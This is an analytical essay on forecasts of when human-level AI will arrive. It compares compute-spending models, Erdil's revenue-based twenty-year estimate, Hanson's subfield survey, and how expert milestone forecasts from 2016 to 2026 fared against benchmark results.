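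The forecast estimates OpenAI's past spending on research and training from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. For spending up to 2030, it uses the company's own projections, as reported by the news site The Information, and it assumes that growth then continues at the rate projected for 2029–2030. It also assumes that price-performance keeps improving as it has since 2018. The forecast slowdown therefore comes entirely from spending, and a separate slowdown in chip improvement would make the delay longer.

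On the projected path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. AI that can complete one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. AI that can complete them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would on the old trend.

More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown begins. Suppose that growth drops to a quarter of its old rate at the start of 2028, about the size of the drop considered in *Slowdown After 2028*. A milestone that was due a year later takes four years and arrives in 2032. One due three years later takes twelve and arrives in 2040. A milestone due in 2027 isn't delayed.

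The bend in the line for large models would lengthen the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed each increase in compute to lengthen the horizon by less than the one before, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

The main objection to the model is that its conclusion is largely built into its assumptions. Its second equation has no term for researchers, human or AI, so more or better researchers can never make up for missing compute. As Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, this rules out a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software on fixed hardware. Past data can't show whether this is right, because compute and research staff grew together. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, using an estimate that OpenAI's staff had grown 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But automated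 researchers might expand the research workforce much faster than that.

The dates also depend on the trend before the slowdown. If horizons double faster than every seven months, AI will reach more of the milestones before spending slows in 2028, so the slowdown won't delay those milestones. A one-month horizon on software tasks is far short of the full range of human abilities, so neither 2029 nor 2033 is a date for human-level AI.

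### Erdil's case for twenty years

Erdil looks at revenue instead of task length. In April 2025, he expected AI to be able to do all remote work, meaning any job a person can do from home, in about 20 years. He gave about a 30% chance that it would happen within 10 years.

He starts by asking how much AI would earn if it did all this work. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, but other countries have fewer such jobs, so he estimates the world total at about $20 trillion. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

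Erdil expects Nvidia's revenue growth rate to fall as the company gets larger. Since early 2023, its annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, reaching $20 trillion would take about 250 years, which he considers far too pessimistic. He instead assumes a path between linear growth and a constant growth rate, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

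A 30% fall with each doubling compounds. If the first doubling takes one year, the second takes 1.4 years, the third takes 2 and the seventh takes 8.5, so all seven take 26 years instead of 7. Erdil's precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled about ten times in the 1990s and, after inflation, at most twice more in the following 25 years.

Erdil also reaches a similar date by estimating how much compute AI will need. AI agents use far more compute per task than earlier systems did because they work through many steps of reasoning before each action. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the research tasks that agents perform. Erdil therefore expects that AI will at first need at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaces. His default estimate is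 that AI work will overtake human work at around 10^26 operations a second, roughly ten times his estimate for all human brains combined. He bases this figure on assumed spending of $10 trillion a year in twenty years' time.

How long it takes to get there depends heavily on growth in computing capacity. Starting from the 4 × 10^21 operations a second that Nvidia's chips could perform at the end of 2024, the arithmetic is as follows:

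| Annual growth in capacity | Time to 10^26 operations a second | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold, the recent rate | 11 years | 2035 |
| 1.6-fold, half of that on a logarithmic scale | 21 years | 2046 |
| 1.4-fold, the pace before Hanson's survey | 29 years | 2054 |

Erdil's figure of twenty years is roughly what we get if the recent growth rate halves and stays there. The amount of compute needed for human-level AI matters less than the growth rate. If it were only a tenth as large, the date would come about two and a half years sooner at the recent growth rate, and about five years sooner at half that rate.

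Most of the disagreement with Erdil is about whether AI could speed up its own development before it had spread through the economy. He thinks this is unlikely because AI research also needs experiments and real-world data, and because a researcher's job is messier than writing code and interpreting results. He calls these arguments "not very strong", and if they are wrong, he thinks such an acceleration is about as likely as not. Overall, he gives roughly a 10% chance that within a decade AI algorithms will improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles.

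Erdil's use of revenue may also put human-level AI too late. Revenue measures what customers have bought, so it can lag well behind what machines are able to do, and the definition requires only that AI be able to do the work. Erdil's defense is that better systems had not yet earned more per chip. In 2025, AI brought in about $10,000 a year for each H100 or its equivalent, roughly the world's average economic output per person, and this figure had not grown since ChatGPT's release.

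The slowdown Erdil expected hasn't appeared in the leading laboratories' spending. In 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on compute was still growing severalfold each year rather than by a constant amount. That doesn't refute a twenty-year forecast, since internet companies also grew quickly until 2000. But if the growth rate falls by 30% at each doubling, the last few doublings take up most of the twenty years, so evidence distinguishing Erdil's path from a much faster one should start to appear well before the end of the decade.

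## How have the estimates fared since 2012?

Hanson's respondents described past progress, but at a constant pace their answers also imply how far each field should have come by now. If a field covered a fraction *f* of the distance in the twenty years before year *Y*, then by 2026 it should have covered

*f* × (20 + 2026 − *Y*) / 20

For an answer of 5% in 2012, this gives 5% × 34/20 = 8.5%. For an answer of 10%, it gives 17%.

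| Subfield | Answer | Expected by 2026 | Reaches human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (Cardie) | 20% in 2013 | 33% | 2093 |
| Language (Kautz) | 10% in 2016 | 15% | 2196 |
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell) | 5% in 2012 | 8.5% | 2392 |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar) | Under 1% in 2014 | Under 1.6% | After 3994 |
| Human-understandable explanation (Husfeldt) | Under 0.5% in 2017 | Under 0.8% | After 5997 |

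Tests of AI usually measure the share of tasks that a system completes. A system that completes 60% of tasks may be much more or much less than 60% of the way to human ability. Test results can therefore reveal only large errors in the forecast pace, but the errors for some subfields are that large.

### Language and explanation

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on language. The study tested language models on about 12,000 examples of text-based work, covering 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the job rated 60% of the results usable without edits, 49.7% at least as good as an average worker's output, and 27% better than average. These figures combine results from 41 models, and the newer models do better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and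 a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Taken literally, 49.7% is close to parity, since an average worker's output would be at least average in quality only a little more than half the time. But the raters also thought that 40% of the results needed editing or redoing, and a worker whose output needed that much correction might lose the job. Mertens and colleagues didn't ask workers to do the same tasks, so we can't tell how much human work the raters would have thought needed editing or redoing. The choice of tasks also favored the machines, because the researchers kept only those where GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time.

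Even with those allowances, language systems have come close to human ability on many written tasks. That fits very poorly with the pace Kautz estimated, which puts the field 15% of the way to human level, and fairly poorly with Cardie's estimate.

Husfeldt's subfield, explanation, has also moved much faster than he judged. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to be able to explain its choice of moves in a computer game by 2026. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's June 2023 article grading the survey's forecasts, lists this as achieved in 2022. However, a model trained on thousands of game commentaries can give a convincing explanation for a move that it chose for some other reason. If Husfeldt meant explanations that give a program's real reasons, this milestone shows little about progress in his field.

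### Analogies, video and grasping

ARC-AGI is probably the closest measure of analogical reasoning, Mitchell's subfield. Its puzzles are designed to test abstract reasoning and to be hard to solve from memory. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%.

Before o3, applying Hanson's method to these scores would have produced an estimate of another 76 years, since AI had covered 5% of the distance to human level in four years. Instead, o3 solved most of the puzzles within the year. Analogical reasoning covers much more than puzzles, such as noticing that a legal dispute resembles an older one, so o3's score doesn't establish that AI matches people across the whole subfield. But it does show that rapid progress can follow years of slow progress with little warning.

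The 2012 video program that Hanson admired scored 26.7% for truth and 7.9% for salience. If the programs of 1992 would have scored zero, progress at a constant pace would bring those scores to about 45% and 13% by 2026. The truth score implies much faster progress than Hanson's 5 to 10%, while the salience score falls within his range.

The evidence on what came later is indirect. In May 2022 DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm, but captioning a still image doesn't require following events over time. The 2016 survey did include a video milestone, which was to build a 3D model of a filmed scene and show it from a new angle. One of Alexander's tables dates this to 2021, but two others mark it as not yet achieved. Researchers could settle whether AI has caught up with people at describing video by repeating the 2012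 test with a current system. They would also need people to write sentences about the same videos, because human sentences probably wouldn't score 100% either.

The milestones suggest slower progress in robotic grasping. The median respondent in 2016 expected robots to be able to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021 and assemble any Lego set by 2026. When Alexander checked in June 2023, robots could do neither. In the 2022 survey, the median estimate for both was 2027.

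Robots still trailed people at handling objects in 2023, but this doesn't confirm Dollar's estimate. A robot that can't fold a shirt as well as the best humans may still be much more than 1.6% of the way to human ability. Dollar had also seen progress accelerate, so he might not have endorsed extending the past average pace into the future.

### Dated forecasts of milestones

Respondents to the 2016 survey gave dates for 32 milestones, so their forecasts can be checked against events. The table shows the median forecasts for seven of them, along with the forecasts from 2022 and Alexander's judgement of when AI succeeded.

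| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
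| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |

Alexander counts six milestones that AI reached earlier than the 2016 experts expected and six where it was late, and concludes that the experts were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. The count is approximate, partly because people can often disagree about when a system first did something. Most of the early milestones involved language or programming, while most of the late ones involved video games or, in the case of laundry, physical objects. The forecasts were accurate on average because the experts expected too little progress in some subfields and too much in others.

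The 2022 respondents did much worse. AI reached nine of their milestones early and none late, and in eight of the nine cases they had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so soon. AI had already reached some of the milestones before the survey. For example, respondents expected AI to beat leading poker professionals in 2027, but the program Pluribus had done so in 2019. They might have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about things that had already happened, but that wouldn't explain their errors on the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

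They also ranked the tasks poorly. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, and the correlation between how soon they expected AI to master a task and how soon it did was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suspects that experts pick a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of a task. In both surveys they placed easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about fifty. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates would have moved six years later if everyone had done only this, and would not have moved if everyone had kept to a fixed date. The forecast date for the median milestone moved by three years. On this account, the 2016 experts' answer of "about seven years" for essays was correct by luck.

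Mathematics has produced the largest errors. In 2016 the median forecast for AI that could prove theorems worth publishing in a top journal was 2066. By 2022 it was 2037, and in 2023 respondents put it 22 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for a harder task, solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert on the LEAP panel was more optimistic, giving a 60% probability by 2040, although this includes AI that only substantially helps people to solve one (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

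In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd thinks the claim is probably right but notes that formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds up, the 2024 respondents' median date was 28 years too late. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems in mathematics, so the forecasts for publishable theorems look badly wrong even if this proof fails.

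### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

Most recent forecasters have underestimated progress even though they knew what language models can do. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably "substantially underestimating" progress.

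This example is striking, but a commenter under the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. The forecasts for 2026 and 2030 differed by three problems. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them.

A second round of the panel had a similar result on a different measure. In spring 2026, AI systems could complete software tasks of up to 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while panelists were still answering, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the expected rise had happened with over seven months to go. In the same round, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert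 expected AGI around 2050. People who underestimate progress over a few months may not do so over decades, but this result is a reason to doubt that the 2050 forecast is too early.

Some forecasters did well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews predictions from 421 people, whom the organizers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research. They underestimated scores in cybersecurity and computer use, and overestimated one coding score. Their largest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue, and the companies reached $30.4 billion.

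Half of these people expected HLMI by 2030, but those who expected it later predicted the results about as well, and if anything slightly better, so the group's success is not clear support for early dates. Forecasters can agree with others about next year's test scores and still think the scores are weak evidence of general ability. This makes it hard to use such scores to decide between a wait of ten years and one of a hundred.

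Todd, who sat on the LEAP panel, scored his own predictions. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the score reached 94% by September 2026. He had tended to measure progress in absolute amounts, so a rise from 2% to 4% looked no larger to him than one from 10% to 12%. He had also assumed that the faster progress since 2024 would partly fade. By his account, the heads of AI companies made the best predictions. They were usually too optimistic, but what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

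The impressions of experienced people have also changed abruptly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later described them as "alien tools" that were shaking up his profession. One person's change of mind proves little about AI, but it matters for Hanson's method, which depends on the judgement of veterans.

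### Hanson's later forecasts

*When will computers be smarter than humans?*, which Hanson wrote when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, gives a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI, much earlier than the 2392 implied by the median answer in his survey. A field that started in 1992 and reached human level in 2150 would cover almost 13% of the distance every twenty years, compared with the 5 to 10% he estimated in 2012.

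Hanson based the later forecast on what people pay for. They spend far more on human workers than on machines, far more on machines than on computers, and far more on computers than on AI. AI's share of this spending had long been very low and was rising very slowly, and Hanson thought people should worry about AI displacing them when that share was high. He was very uncertain about the date but "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, and he offered to bet on it.

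He also thought brain emulations were only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first, a much weaker claim than he made in *The Age of Em*.

The show notes for Hanson's interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution include the topics "Achieving full human level AI in the next 60-90 years" and "A several century innovation pause". The notes give no probabilities, so the 60 to 90 years could be the time he thinks remains before innovation stalls rather than a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. Neither the article nor the notes are dated, so neither should be read as his response to the results of 2025 and 2026.

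But we can apply his measure to those years. Erdil estimated that all the work people could do remotely is worth about $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, or 0.03% of Erdil's figure. A year later, the total, now including xAI, was $30.4 billion, or 0.15%. By July 2026, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion, or 0.5%.

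AI's share is still very low, as Hanson said, but it is no longer rising slowly. When it would become large depends on how we extend the trend. If revenue kept growing 4.8-fold a year, as it did in 2025, it would reach $20 trillion in about three and a half years. If it instead kept rising by as many dollars a month as in the first seven months of 2026, it would take more than 160 years. Neither pace is likely to last, but the same choice between assuming a constant growth rate and a constant yearly increase separates Hanson's survey estimate from much shorter ones.

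### What still supports a long wait

The small share could mean that current AI is far from human ability, or that businesses are slow to use it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for the first explanation in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He reasons that companies hire people all the time, even though good workers are hard to identify and bad hires are costly, so they should find it easier to adopt an AI worker that has already proved itself and can be copied. If AI could do what knowledge workers do, he argues, customers would spend trillions of dollars a year on it. He put revenue four orders of magnitude below that level, which seems too low. Revenue at the time was about three orders of magnitude below the $20 trillion for remote work, and by July 2026 the gap was a little over two.

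AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* supports the other explanation. It distinguishes between better models, the products built on them, early adoption, and the reorganization of work around them. That reorganization takes decades and has not really begun, even in software engineering. If this is right, Hanson's measure will lag far behind what AI can do. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander similarly thinks that more capable systems will probably arrive before businesses have finished adopting the earlier ones. He gives even odds that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs from AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human experts in 90% of fields.

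Slow economic effects therefore support Hanson's estimate only if Patel's explanation is the better one. Todd reports no large effects on GDP or employment so far. Most forecasters expected this, including many who thought AI would improve quickly, so it is weak evidence for either side.

The case against benchmarks is stronger. Epoch AI notes that tests of AI research consist mostly of tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the use of elaborate benchmarks to predict automation "fundamentally flawed", even when experts take great care to make the tasks realistic. The ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected have a related weakness, because they cover single pieces of written work, while a person who holds a job also has to decide what work needs doing,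 remember earlier decisions and deal with problems.

On the other hand, those ratings make it harder to argue that progress is confined to a few favorable subfields. Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% on the written parts of installation, maintenance and repair, and newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Hanson's list gives each subfield its own pace, as though each had to advance separately. Since 2022, one kind of system has advanced language, explanation and programming together. This is closer to the situation McCluskey described, in which one successful method makes many others unnecessary.

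That method has not yet had the same visible success with physical objects. Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical tasks, so their results are not evidence that robots will soon catch up. A forecaster who expects robots to need another fifty years can reasonably expect HLMI to take at least that long, because its definition includes every task. The LEAP panel's definition of AGI covers only work that is not primarily physical, so slow progress in robotics would delay it much less. Such slow progress also gives little support to Hanson's date of 2150, which answered a question about matching most people in every "learning, reasoning, or intellectual domain".
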